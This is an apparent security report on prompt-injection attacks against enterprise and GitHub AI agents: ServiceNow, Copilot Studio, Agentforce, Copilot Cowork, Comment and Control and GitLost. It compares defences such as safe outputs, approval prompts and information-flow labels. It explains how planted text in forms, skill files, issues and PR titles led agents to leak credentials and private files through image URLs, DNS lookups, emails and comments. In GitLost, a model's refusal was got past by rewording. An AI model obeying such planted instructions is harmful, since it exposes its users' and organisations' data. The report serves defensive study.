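It's less clear how many customers were exposed. The default settings let the agents find each other, but the attack also requires tools that run without a person's approval, and AppOmni doesn't say whether the record agent's tools do so by default. It gives no success rate either. AppOmni also had a product to sell, software for monitoring Now Assist agents that it announced on 19 November (AppOmni, 2025).

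Costello recommends requiring approval for any tool that changes records or sends email, and splitting agents into small teams that each do one job. Separate teams would have stopped this attack, because the ticket agent couldn't edit records. They wouldn't have helped if the administrator had asked the record agent to read the planted ticket, since that agent could read the confidential text and copy it. Costello accepts that separation only limits the damage. In other tests, he got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and, where ServiceNow could send mail, to email the contents of records to an outside address.

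### Form submissions and the agent's own email

Email is a useful outlet for an attacker who has no account on the company's systems. Zenity Labs had already demonstrated this on Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for building agents with little or no programming, in a test whose timeline begins in February 2025. Its researchers built a replica of an agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had made, and emailed it instructions. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), the agent replied with customer data from Salesforce. Zenity Labs criticised McKinsey for letting any incoming email start the agent.

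On 15 April 2026 the start-up Capsule Security published two attacks that began with forms. ShareLeak affected Copilot Studio agents that process SharePoint form submissions. PipeLeak affected Salesforce's Agentforce through the same kind of public lead form as ForcedLeak. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that text typed into these forms could override the agent's intended task. The agent then used its own email action to send form or lead data to the attacker.

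An allowlist of web addresses, such as Salesforce's Trusted URLs, doesn't stop an agent from emailing customer data out of the company. The email leaves through the company's normal mail service and needn't contain a web address.

Email has an advantage for the defender over a GitHub comment, because the recipient's address shows who will get the message. A company could hold any message an agent addresses to a stranger, but that would include a sales agent's messages to new leads, which are part of its job. If the company allowed only addresses already in the customer database, an attacker could add their own by entering it in the form.

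Microsoft gave ShareLeak the identifier CVE-2026-21520. Claw Times says that Capsule reported it on 24 November 2025 and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026. Tenable's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) dates the public entry to 22 January and gives a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Microsoft rated the vulnerability "Critical", according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), which also lists an official fix and no known exploitation. Claw Times claims that the patch didn't fully prevent data from leaking, but this is unconfirmed.

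Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and had made human confirmation the default when an agent sends email. Capsule said Salesforce had not assigned PipeLeak a CVE number. The new default is probably more useful than the fix for that one scenario, since it also applies to attacks that Capsule didn't try. The person approving an email can check the recipient and the text together. But a company that wants an agent to answer leads overnight will have to turn confirmation off or have someone on duty to approve the emails.

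Capsule sells software that checks an agent's actions before they run, and it published its findings on the day it announced $7 million in funding, as Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026) reports. It had an obvious interest in making the risk look large. But Microsoft and Salesforce both made fixes, so Capsule's word isn't the only evidence that the flaws existed.

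### Copilot Cowork's messages to its own user

In May 2026 PromptArmor reported a leak in which Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent then in preview, messaged only the person using it. Copilot Cowork works with a user's email, Teams chats and files under that user's permissions. It runs in Microsoft's cloud, largely on Anthropic's Claude models.

Microsoft's *Application card* for Cowork states that the product asks for approval before sending an email or posting in Teams. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* found that Cowork sent messages immediately when the recipient was the user, and that users had no setting to change this. Microsoft presumably considered such messages harmless.

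In PromptArmor's demonstration, the user has added a skill file from the internet, and the file contains hidden instructions. When the user asks Cowork to review their week's work, Cowork follows the skill. It obtains pre-authenticated download links for the user's OneDrive and SharePoint files, which let anyone who has them download the files without logging in. Cowork then puts the links into the addresses of images on the attacker's server and sends the images to the user in a Teams message. When the user opens Teams, Teams requests the images and thereby sends the links to the attacker's server.

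The leak therefore has two stages. The agent first writes a message internally, and then the program in which the user reads it makes an outside request.

| | Sending the message | Opening the message |
|---|---|---|
| Program making the request | Cowork, in Microsoft's cloud | The user's Teams or Outlook |
| Destination | The user's own chat or inbox | The attacker's server |
| Time | During the agent's task | Whenever the user reads the message |
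| Where a control could act | Approval before sending | Blocking outside images |

Cowork didn't need to contact the attacker's server, so a filter on Cowork's traffic would have found only a connection to another Microsoft service. The image rules on Cowork's page wouldn't have applied, because the images loaded in Teams. An office firewall that allowed only approved websites could have blocked the request to the attacker's server. Without that restriction, the request would have looked much like any other image loading in a message.

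On 26 May, Willison (2026) discussed the attack and called preventing leaks the biggest challenge in designing agents. Microsoft had checked who would receive the message, which went only to the user, but hadn't accounted for what Teams and Outlook would do when the user opened it.

The links could also leak more data than an image address, which can hold only a fairly small amount. A short link can give the attacker an entire spreadsheet. The attacker then downloads the file directly from Microsoft, so its contents never pass through the agent's message or the victim's network.

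PromptArmor's attack worked in all five trials, but this is a small sample. An attack that succeeds 55 per cent of the time would still succeed five times in a row about 5 per cent of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Even a 55 per cent success rate would be alarming. The attack's instructions took up only five lines of an 81-line skill file. The attack also worked when PromptArmor selected Claude Opus 4.7, which found and leaked more documents than the default setting.

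That result looks very different from the figure of about 0.1 per cent for single attacks on Opus 4.7 in Gray Swan's benchmark. The most likely explanation is that skills are supposed to contain instructions. A model can treat commands in an ordinary document as suspicious, but it has to follow a skill's commands for the skill to be useful.

The user would have had trouble noticing the attack. Cowork's task details listed its actions but never showed the contents of the malicious message, even if the user clicked on the Teams action. Users can also schedule a weekly review to run unattended, and a poisoned skill could then leak new files every week.

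PromptArmor suggests that administrators block file downloads for sensitive SharePoint sites, which stops Cowork from obtaining the links. People can then open those files only in a browser and can't print them, sync them or use them in the Word and Excel apps. The fix is also only partial, because Copilot can still read the files. An injected agent could therefore put a summary or a few important figures in the image address. Stopping Teams and Outlook from loading outside images in messages that an agent wrote would address both kinds of leak, though those messages would lose some decorative images.

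PromptArmor presented the attack as a risk in the product's design rather than a specific bug, and its account mentions no fix. It separately reported a vulnerability that let data leave Cowork's sandbox directly. Attackers may not need a skill file, because Cowork also reads email, calendar invitations and messages from outsiders. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) later reported three attacks that use emails to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product involved in EchoLeak.

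### Who can read an internal record

Outsiders may be able to read a record called "internal", because the word usually refers to where the record is stored or which company owns it, not who can open it. A Teams chat may include a supplier or a guest from another company, and a support ticket usually has a customer at the other end. An agent that posts confidential text in such a chat or ticket has disclosed it to an outsider, even though the text is still on the company's own account.

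PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) lists ways the audience can be wider than an employee expects. Old Teams memberships stay active, some SharePoint sites are open to the whole company, and some OneDrive files are open to anyone with the link. People who join a channel later may find Cowork's posts in its history. Link previews in recipients' programs can create another two-stage leak.

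An agent can give more people access to private text without writing any of it. Cowork can reorganise folders, and PromptArmor warns that this could move sensitive files to places with looser permissions. For example, an injected agent could move a salary spreadsheet from a restricted site to one that every employee and several contractors can read. The request needs only the file's identity and new location, so a data-loss scanner that examines the request would find no salaries.

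Text from outsiders also gets into systems that look internal. Willison describes a Zenity attack that relied on companies automatically turning support emails from Zendesk, a helpdesk service, into Jira tickets. When a developer asked Cursor's agent about such a ticket, it sent a secret from the company's code to an outside address. Cursor advised users to connect only to servers with trusted content, but a developer could easily have assumed that the company's own Jira qualified.

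Attackers have so far mostly used customer databases to get in. None of the published attacks on Salesforce agents described here used a customer record as the place where the attacker collected the data. ForcedLeak and PipeLeak both started with a submitted lead, but ForcedLeak sent the data out through an image and PipeLeak through an email. SalesBleed, which Zenity published in September 2026, also started with a lead form. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, it leaked company names and deal sizes through DNS, the system that computers use to look up host names. A lookup for a name under an attacker's domain can carry data in that name to the attacker's server, even if no page loads. This got around the Trusted URLs list until Salesforce fixed the flaw on 18 August.

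Attackers have changed business records for purposes other than collecting data. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes an agent that leaked credit card data and booked a free trip. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* explains that the attacker had the agent set the price in the booking record to zero. The edit was fraud, and the attacker didn't use it to collect the card data.

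A likely reason is that someone who fills in a sales form normally can't see the resulting record. But companies give some customers and partners a login to view their own orders or shared deals. If an agent can write to a field that appears there, an attacker with such a login could collect data from it, as Costello's user did from the ServiceNow ticket.

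## Public comments from agents in GitHub Actions, April to July 2026

GitHub Actions is an automation service that runs a project's scripts (*workflows*) on a virtual machine when a chosen event happens, such as someone opening an issue or a pull request. Programmers have long used it to test proposed code, and AI companies now offer agents that run there to review code, fix bugs or sort new issues. These agents usually run with nobody watching, whereas the developers in the 2025 demonstrations were at their computers while the agent worked and had some chance of stopping it.

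The workflow starts automatically, so a stranger can start the agent by filing an issue, and nobody approves its tool calls. The earlier cases had approval prompts, although these were a weak defence because people tired of reading them. GitHub presents the lack of real-time supervision as a benefit because it lets a company automate more of its software work.

By default, the agent also shares a machine with everything else in the workflow run, including any credentials. The workflow may need one key to call the language model and another to publish the finished software. These keys are in environment variables (named settings for programs) and configuration files that every process can read, so an agent that can run commands can search for them.

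Many of these agents also have to reply in public, where the person who planted the instructions can read the answer. Anyone who can read the project can usually read the run log too.

### Comment and Control

On 15 April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack that relied on all of these conditions. He had developed it with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, and called it Comment and Control, after the "command and control" servers that intruders usually use to direct malware. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, the attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent.

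Anthropic's agent reviews pull requests for security flaws. The researchers put instructions in a pull request's title, and the agent ran commands that found credentials on the machine. It then reported the credentials as a security finding. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* describes the agent posting its own API key as a comment. Credentials could also end up in the Actions log.

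The Nx attacker of August 2025 also started with a pull request title. In both attacks, a title written by a stranger determined what ran on the project's machine, though in Guan's attack a language model read the title and chose the commands.

Google's agent handles routine coding tasks. The researchers planted instructions in an issue's title and comments, bypassed the agent's guardrails and obtained a complete API key. For Copilot, they used the same kind of hidden comment as in CamoLeak. This version required the victim to assign the issue to Copilot by hand. A maintainer who read the issue first would not have seen the hidden text.

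The agents leaked the credentials through a pull request comment, an issue comment or a git commit (a saved change to the project's files), according to VPN Central's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot*. The attacker needed no server. Copilot's network firewall did not stop the leak because it allowed the route the data took.

A GitHub default limits who can carry out the attack through a pull request. Outsiders normally propose changes from a *fork*, their own copy of the project, and OODA Loop notes that Actions doesn't by default give secrets to a workflow that a fork's pull request starts. But this depends on which trigger the project uses, and a project that wants an agent to review outsiders' code has a reason to choose one that provides secrets. The default doesn't cover issues and comments, because they don't come from forks.

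All three vendors confirmed the findings. Google paid a bounty of $1,337 and GitHub paid $500. Anthropic rated the problem critical and paid $100.

Guan wasn't satisfied with the fixes. Google added text to the agent's standing instructions telling it how to behave, but left its tools unchanged. Supabase had tried a similar warning in 2025 and concluded that it wasn't enough. Anthropic blocked one command, ps, which lists the programs running on a machine. Guan thought Anthropic should instead have allowed only the tools that a security review needs.

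Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's agent still worked in principle, but he had not attempted a full bypass of the fix. Elad Meged got around two of Anthropic's fixes to Claude Code's GitHub agent, which suggests that Guan's doubts were reasonable.

GitHub accurately classified the problem as a known architectural limitation, but that classification doesn't protect anyone. Guan agreed that the cause was architectural, because these agents read strangers' text on the same machine that holds the secrets. He expected the same pattern in Slack bots, Jira agents and email agents. The Jira and Copilot Studio demonstrations partly support him, since those agents also leaked data through their own write actions, although they leaked business data and not their own keys.

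### A read-only agent and a separate job that writes

GitHub already had a product, Agentic Workflows, that keeps access keys away from the agent. GitHub began previewing it in February 2026, according to mcp.directory's *GitLost*. A team describes the job in ordinary English in a Markdown file, which a compiler turns into a workflow for Actions. The top of the Markdown file sets the event that starts the agent, the agent's permissions, the model it uses and the writes it may request. GitHub fully released the product on its Free, Team and Enterprise plans on 28 October 2026, according to Rojas (2026) in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*.

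GitHub says it designed the system on the assumption that an agent would try to read things it shouldn't and to "abuse legitimate channels to perform unwanted actions". The designers therefore had something like a write-back channel in mind from the start.

The agent runs in its own container, and its web traffic goes through the firewall with the domain allowlist. A separate proxy holds the key for the language model and forwards the agent's requests to the model. An MCP gateway in another container holds the token for reading GitHub. If Guan's instructions had taken over this agent, it could not simply have read the key or the token from its environment.

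Coding agents need compilers and other tools, and installing a second copy of them would have meant opening the firewall to more hosts. GitHub compromised by letting the agent read the virtual machine's file system but not change most of it. It also covers selected folders with empty ones, so the protection depends partly on whether GitHub selected the right folders.

The agent also has no permission to write to GitHub. When it wants to post a comment, it calls a tool on a server that GitHub calls *safe outputs*, and the server only records the request in a file. After the agent has exited, a separate job that does have write permission reads the file, checks each request and carries it out. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), dated 1 October, expresses the separation as a condition that must hold throughout the agent's run:

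permissions(agent) ∩ {issues: write, pull-requests: write, …} = ∅

The agent has no write permissions. An attacker who takes it over gets read access and can make requests.

The specification requires the checks to run in a fixed order:

1. The request must have the right fields, such as a title and body for a new issue.
2. The number of requests of each type must be within the limit that the workflow's author set. If there are too many, the job rejects the batch.
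3. The job removes dangerous content from the text, including malicious addresses and strings that look like credentials.
4. If the author has listed permitted domains, the job removes links and images that point anywhere else.
5. If the request names another repository, that repository must be on a list. Without a list, the agent can write only to the repository where the workflow runs.
6. The job fills in references to items that didn't exist when the agent made the request, such as an issue that the agent has just proposed.
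7. The job sends the write to GitHub.

A request that fails one of the first six steps never reaches the last.

These limits stop a hijacked agent from deleting files or opening hundreds of issues, and by default they stop it from writing to someone else's repository. The fourth step can also stop the image leaks of earlier years if the author has kept the domain list tight.

A comment that passes the checks goes straight onto a public page, and nobody has to approve it first. A preview mode shows what the job would have done, but according to the specification, routine manual approval creates a bottleneck and defeats the purpose of automation, which is true for a busy public project.

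### GitLost and the private README

On 6 July 2026 Noma Security, the company that had found ForcedLeak, published an attack on Agentic Workflows that needed only one such comment. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The workflow read the issue's title and body and could reply with a comment. It could also read other repositories, public and private. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) points out that Noma used its own repositories for the test.

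The researchers filed an issue that looked like a routine follow-up from a vice-president of sales after a customer meeting. Its ordinary requests included questions about the contents of README files. The agent fetched a README from a public repository and another from a private one, and the workflow posted both in a comment on the public issue. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), the researchers also targeted a third repository, but it had no README.

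An attacker needs a GitHub account to file an issue, but it can be a new one with no connection to the organisation. Noma's statement that an attacker needs no credentials is therefore nearly right.

The attacker needs something to start the workflow. Levi says a GitHub automation assigned the issue, but according to mcp.directory, the researchers assigned it themselves. Outsiders normally can't assign issues on other people's projects, so an attack triggered by assignment would depend on an automatic rule or an unsuspecting member of staff. Levi adds that the attack also worked with other triggers. If a workflow runs whenever someone opens an issue, an outsider could start it without help.

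The private README held only a title and a few words, so the test leaked nothing valuable. But a GitHub comment can hold about 65,000 characters, enough for a long source file. Each run allowed one comment, so an attacker who wanted more data could file more issues.

The agent didn't comply at first. Levi tried variations until a small change in wording got the answer. Expert Insights reports Noma's explanation that the model refused the request when it was made alone but accepted it when it read as a continuation of the existing task. Noma's published run is good evidence that the attack can work, but one run doesn't show how often it would.

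Accounts differ on which protection failed. mcp.directory says it was a separate job that scans the agent's proposed output for threats, but Levi describes a model that changed its answer instead of refusing, which sounds more like the agent itself. Expert Insights says the agent was Copilot, but the workflow file reproduced by mcp.directory, which is probably better evidence, lists Claude Opus 4.6.

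### How an ordinary comment passed the other layers

Apart from the refusal, the protections seem to have worked as GitHub designed them to. The table compares what each one could prevent with what the attacker needed. It is based on GitHub's design and the published workflow file.

| Protection | What it prevented | Why the comment still went out |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Changes to the private repository | The attacker only needed a read |
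| Token kept outside the agent's container | Theft of the token | The gateway used the token on the agent's behalf |
| Firewall | Uploads to an unlisted host | A later job posted the comment on GitHub |
| List of permitted writes | Pull requests, new issues and other writes | Comments were on the list |
| Limit on the number of writes | A flood of comments | One comment was enough |
| Removal of credentials and bad links | Leaks of recognisable keys | The README contained neither |
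| Limit on target repositories | Writes to other repositories | The issue was in the workflow's own repository |

The workflow's author had permitted comments because the agent's job was to answer issues. mcp.directory points out that the settings restricted which repositories the agent could read and which actions it could take, but nothing checked whether the text of a permitted comment came from a private repository.

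The comment quoted both the public and the private README, so even a reviewer who read all of it could have spotted the leak only if they knew that one of the repositories was private.

If the workflow ran on GitHub's virtual machines, as workflows usually do, neither the private read nor the public write would have passed through the company's own firewall.

The 2025 demonstration with the Pac-Man pull request worked in much the same way, except that its agent had one token for both reading and writing. GitHub had since separated read and write permissions, but that didn't prevent the leak. The separation stops an agent from making unauthorized changes, but text must still pass from the part that reads to the part that writes so that the agent can report what it finds.

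### The token that reached the private repository

The agent could not have read the private README with the workflow's standard permissions. Those permissions, set at the top of the workflow file, allowed read access to code, issues and pull requests, but the token that Actions supplies for this covers only the repository where the workflow runs.

According to GitHub's documentation, access to other private repositories requires extra authentication, such as a *personal access token* that someone creates by hand and stores as a secret. Its creator can select particular repositories or "All repositories". The researchers had supplied such a token, which mcp.directory describes as read-only but broad in scope. The server that used it was also in read-only mode.

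The researchers did this deliberately. In a real organisation, the person who writes a workflow might not be the one who decided what its token can access. According to the February 2026 version of GitHub's page on tokens, the GitHub tools use a dedicated token if one exists, otherwise a general token for agentic workflows, and the standard token if neither exists. If a colleague had stored a token with broad access for one workflow, a second workflow in the same repository could presumably use it by default, even if the second one only answered strangers' questions.

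GitHub removed one reason for keeping personal access tokens about a month before Noma published. *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (GitHub, 2026), a notice dated 11 June, announced that the workflows could run on the standard token and mentioned the security risk of managing long-lived personal tokens. Teams should now have fewer personal tokens in their secret stores, but a team that wants its agent to read several private repositories still needs a token with broader access than the standard one.

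It is unclear whether the researchers had relaxed a default limit on which repositories the agent could read. The published configuration has one setting for the repositories the agent may read and another that filters content by how much GitHub trusts its author. Both settings took their values from variables when the workflow ran, and mcp.directory reproduces only the variables' names. The agent read the file, so the repository setting must have either allowed access to the private repository or failed to work. If the default would have blocked that read, GitLost is weaker evidence about ordinary installations than Noma implies.

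The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that GitHub did not respond when The Register, a technology news site, asked for comment. GitHub knew beforehand that Noma would publish. Noma had proposed that the documentation warn teams about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added this warning when the news broke. At the time, mcp.directory also found no code fix or CVE number.

### A misconfigured workflow or a flawed design

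Several developers told the researchers in comments on the test issue that GitHub had done nothing wrong. According to mcp.directory, one objected that the researchers had chosen to create a token with access to private repositories and give it to an AI. Another quoted GitHub's documentation, which tells users to give access to as few repositories as possible. On Hacker News, a commenter compared the setup to running strangers' code in an ordinary workflow that holds secrets, which programmers already know not to do.

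A broad token caused this particular leak. With the standard token, the same issue and model would have produced no private text. The token's access is also the easiest part to fix. An organisation can give each workflow a token for one repository and keep broad tokens away from any workflow that strangers can start.

The set-up that the demonstration assumes is plausible. A triage agent is more useful if it can check whether a bug comes from a private library, and one broad token is more convenient than several narrow ones. Nobody has published a count of organisations with such a set-up, so the size of the risk is unknown, but mcp.directory guesses that there are more than most security teams have checked.

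The comparison with running strangers' code also has a weakness, because a project can usually test outsiders' code without giving it any secrets but can't run a triage agent without letting it act on what outsiders write. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes a commenter who makes this point about SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers fixed that by sending commands and data separately. An issue can't be treated purely as data, because it often contains a request that the agent is supposed to fulfil, such as a question about what a README says.

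Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive whom InfoQ also quotes, argues that a private repository was only ever an organisational boundary, and that it held while every reader was a human employee. That is too sweeping, since GitHub does block outsiders who try to open the repository themselves. The boundary fails when an insider's agent reads a private file and repeats its contents to an outsider. A careless employee could do the same, but would probably be suspicious of a vice-president asking for the file in public.

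Another commenter on Hacker News proposed giving the agent no permission that the person talking to it lacks. This is a good rule for GitLost, because an agent answering a stranger who can't open the private repository couldn't open it either. But if the vice-president had been real and had permission to read the file, the agent would have been allowed to fetch it and would still have posted it where everyone could read it. A public comment therefore also needs a check on who will be able to read it.

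Both readings are partly right. The researchers' token gave the agent access to the private file, and GitHub's design then treated the comment as safe because of its type, number and destination. A team can fix its own token's permissions today but can't easily fix the design, and teams that need access to several repositories have to rely on that design.

After listing its defences against prompt injection in the October specification, GitHub admits that an agent may still produce "legitimate-seeming but contextually inappropriate content within configured limits". The GitLost comment fits that description well. The remedies GitHub lists are monitoring, anomaly detection and periodic review, which mostly find a leak after it has happened. By then GitHub may have emailed the comment to everyone following the issue, including the person who opened it, so deleting the comment wouldn't recover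 the text. GitHub also concedes in the specification that disguised or unfamiliar credentials can get past its scanner.

GitHub lists the exposure of private data in a public place as a separate risk. Its first example is an agent putting private source code into text bound for a public repository. A guard now restricts such writes by default, but a workflow's author can turn it off unless the workflow uses a strict mode that prevents this. GitHub lists the ability to turn off the guard as a remaining risk.

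GitHub had promised, in an earlier account of the design, controls based on whether a repository is public or private. It isn't clear whether this guard arrived before or after GitLost, or whether it would have stopped the attack. According to the specification, the default applies to "private workflows", but Noma's workflow ran in a public repository with a token that could read a private one.

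## Controls that check the content and audience of a write, 2025 to 2026

GitLost's comment went out because no check compared the source of its text with the people who could read it. Since May 2025, companies and researchers have proposed several controls that make some form of this comparison. Other controls make it unnecessary by limiting what the agent can read.

### One repository per session

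Invariant published a rule with its Pac-Man demonstration. The rule compares each tool call that acts on a repository with earlier calls in the same session, and reports a violation if the owner or repository name has changed. An agent that starts work on the public game can read all of the game's files and answer every issue, but it can't then open a private repository.

By that logic, the rule would have stopped both the Pac-Man leak and GitLost, since each attack required the agent to read a second repository. This is an inference, because Invariant's post gives no test results for the rule.

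The rule covers only listed tools, and only if their inputs name a repository. A search across everything the user owns might not name one, so someone would have to block it separately. The rule also doesn't help when public and private data are in the same place, as in the Supabase demonstration, where one database held both the attacker's ticket and the secret tokens.

The rule's main drawback is that it ignores who can read each repository. An agent that compares a bug in one public project with the code of another would break the rule, even though nothing private is involved. A token limited to one repository gives similar protection without extra software. Invariant considers such tokens too rigid, but they are probably the easiest protection to adopt for an agent that answers strangers.

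### Scanning for keys

In August 2025 GitHub extended *push protection*, its scanner for leaked credentials, to its hosted MCP server. GitHub scans the inputs of every tool call that involves a public repository. If the scanner finds a credential, the server blocks the call and gives the user a link to override the block. The feature is free on all plans. According to later documentation, it also covers private repositories that have Advanced Security, a paid product.

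The original version checked the audience, since it scanned only calls involving public repositories. But it looked only for credentials, and GitHub warned that it "won't stop non-secret data leaks". It would have let through the salary in the Pac-Man pull request and the private README in GitLost.

The scanner looks better suited to the Comment and Control leaks, in which agents posted access keys. However, it covers calls to GitHub's MCP server, and an automated workflow can post a comment through GitHub's ordinary interface instead. The scanner would presumably have stopped those leaks only if the agents had posted through the MCP server.

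Agentic Workflows also has a broader content check, which GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes as a separate job in which an AI model reviews the agent's proposed writes for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations. If the model finds a threat, none of the writes go out. Unlike a pattern scanner, it could recognise a salary as private. But the reviewer has only the agent's saved output and original instructions, not access to the live repositories, so it may not be able to tell that an ordinary paragraph came from a private README. It could also be fooled, because it normally uses the same model as the agent and reads text that an attacker may have influenced.

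### Asking the user

Human approval is the most flexible control because a person can recognise a salary and judge whether a stranger should see it. In practice people approve nearly everything, though the only measured rate among the cases described here is Anthropic's figure of about 93 per cent for Claude Code. That figure covers all requests, most of them presumably legitimate, so it doesn't show how often people approve an attack.

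The usual settings also ask for approval late. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, note that GitHub Copilot Chat in the editor VS Code runs read-only tools without asking and requests approval for the rest. In an attack like the one on the Pac-Man project, the user would get no prompt when the agent opened the private files. The prompt for the write would show the text but not its source.

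Kolluri and colleagues suggest that prompts show the data's origin and security labels. A prompt that read "This text draws on a private repository and everyone will be able to see it" would give the user the fact they need. The researchers did not build or test such a prompt.

The researchers did build a way to ask the user less often, which they call *endorsement*. If an email from outside contains ten jobs for the agent, the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. This is less tiring, but a mistaken endorsement lets all ten actions through. The researchers decided against a similar blanket permission for releasing private data, because whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the situation.

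None of this helps an agent that runs overnight or in GitHub Actions with nobody there to answer.

### Labels that follow the data

*Information-flow control* labels data with who may see it, copies the label to anything derived from that data, and blocks writes to places with a wider audience. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning formalised the idea in 1976.

In the version that Kolluri and colleagues use, the label is a set of permitted readers. When an agent combines two texts, only people allowed to read both may read the result, so its label is the intersection of the two sets. The agent may write somewhere only if

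audience of the write ⊆ permitted readers of the data

Suppose Ana maintains a public game. She also shares a private game engine with Ben and a private website with Carla. Her agent works through these steps in one session, and the software labels the session based on everything the agent has read so far.

| Step | Who can read that place | Permitted readers of the session's data afterwards | Decision |
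|---|---|---|---|
| Read a stranger's issue on the game | Everyone | Everyone | Allowed |
| Reply to the issue | Everyone | Everyone | Allowed |
| Read the engine's code | Ana, Ben | Ana, Ben | Allowed |
| Comment again on the public issue | Everyone | Ana, Ben | Refused |
| Comment on an issue in the engine's repository | Ana, Ben | Ana, Ben | Allowed |
| Read the website's code | Ana, Carla | Ana | Allowed |
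| Comment again in the engine's repository | Ana, Ben | Ana | Refused |

The software blocks the second public comment however the agent words or encodes it, and whether or not the model was following a planted instruction. It blocks the last comment because Ben is not allowed to read Carla's project. A check that only separated public from private would have missed that leak.

A check like this should have stopped the Pac-Man leak and GitLost. It should also have stopped the ServiceNow leak, where the user who owned the ticket had no right to read the confidential one. It should have stopped the Supabase leak too, if someone had labelled the table of tokens. These are all inferences from how the check works.

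Copilot Cowork's messages would have been harder to stop. Cowork wrote only to its own user, who was allowed to read the data, and the leak happened when Teams loaded an image. To prevent it, the software would have had to count the image server's owner as a recipient of the message.

Labels also block harmless writes. Once Ana's agent has read the engine's code, it can't post even "Thanks, fixed" on the public issue, because the software can't determine which parts of the session influenced the model's words. Restrictions accumulate as the agent reads more, a problem called *label creep*. Ana can start a new session for public replies, or she can inspect the text and release it (*declassification*).

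*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) raises the possibility of softer labels that estimate how much of an output came from each source. These labels would cause fewer refusals, but the estimates can be wrong, so a system that relied on them would lose some of the guarantee.

A second kind of label records whether the data is trustworthy. Under Microsoft's rules, an agent may send data if every recipient is allowed to read it, or if the agent decided to send it before any untrusted text could influence that decision. The second condition lets a user ask an agent to email a confidential report to an outside accountant. Once untrusted text, such as an issue written by a stranger, has entered the session, the agent may send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

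A label can use a level instead of listing people by name. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes giving each reply channel a level, with a public chat at the lowest level and a company chat that requires a login above it. Levels are easier to maintain than lists of readers, but a company chat that includes a supplier would get the wrong level.

### GitHub's integrity filter and write-sink rules

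GitHub has built part of such a system into Agentic Workflows. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains how it handles trust. A gateway between the agent and GitHub's MCP server ranks each item by its author and by whether a maintainer has vetted it, then removes items below a chosen level before the model receives them.

In its reference page, GitHub defines the levels in this order:

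merged > approved > unapproved > none > blocked

Code that maintainers have merged ranks highest. "Approved" covers posts by a project's owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories. "Unapproved" covers contributors from outside that group, "none" covers people with no history on the project, and "blocked" covers accounts the maintainers have banned. Public repositories default to "approved", and private ones have no filter by default.

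It's unclear whether the default would have stopped GitLost. An attacker could use a new account, and the gateway would have removed an issue opened by one. But GitHub describes the filter as acting on tool calls, and a workflow can also put the text of the issue that started it directly in the agent's prompt. GitHub first neutralises mentions, HTML tags and untrusted links in that text, but this wouldn't remove a request written in plain English.

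Like lockdown mode, the filter hides reports from outsiders. For triage, GitHub suggests the "unapproved" level, which still excludes newcomers with no history. Maintainers can let in a single issue by adding a chosen label to it or, if they turn the feature on, by giving it a thumbs-up. Both methods rely on a person, who may miss instructions in a hidden comment like the one in CamoLeak. If a program copies customers' tickets into a private repository as issues, the filter would presumably treat the customers' words as approved.

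GitHub uses secrecy tags to control where private data goes. Text from a private repository carries a tag naming that repository, and an agent may read the text only if it already has the tag. The agent may write only to places whose tags include all of its own. A public issue has no secrecy tags, so an agent with permission to read private code couldn't comment there. This is stricter than the rule in Ana's session, where the agent could reply in public until it read the engine's code.

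GitHub's software did not yet enforce this rule when GitHub Next wrote its undated post. It tracked where private data went but did not stop it, and according to the post, the filter "cannot prevent leaks across repos". GitHub's October 2026 specification describes a default guard on writes to public places, so the company may have added enforcement since.

The gateway's documentation suggests how enforcement could still fail. GitHub's *gh-aw-mcpg* (2026), the documentation for the version released in April, describes a *write-sink* rule, which lists the secrecy tags that an output server accepts. For an agent that may read one private repository, the recommended list contains that repository's tag, but for an agent that may read "all" repositories, it is an asterisk, which accepts everything. The check would therefore be weakest for the agents with the widest access. GitHub's reference gives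 "all" as the default when a workflow's author names no repositories.

Even the narrow setting might let a leak through. The recommended list matches what the agent may read, and the rule applies to the server that collects the agent's output, not to the page where the text appears. Judging from the documented settings, text from a listed private repository would therefore reach the output server, and a later job could post it on a public issue. A list without private tags should block such text.

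GitHub's draft *MCP Gateway Specification* lists ten tests of these policies, all of which concern the trust levels. None checks that private text stays out of a public place. GitHub plans to extend the labels to services such as Jira and Slack. Each service will need its own component that determines who can read what there, but the part that compares labels can stay the same.

### CaMeL and FIDES

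An agent under strict labels soon becomes useless if it reads untrusted text directly, because each piece restricts what it may do next. In 2023, Willison proposed avoiding this by using two language models, one that plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, and another that reads that text but has no tools.

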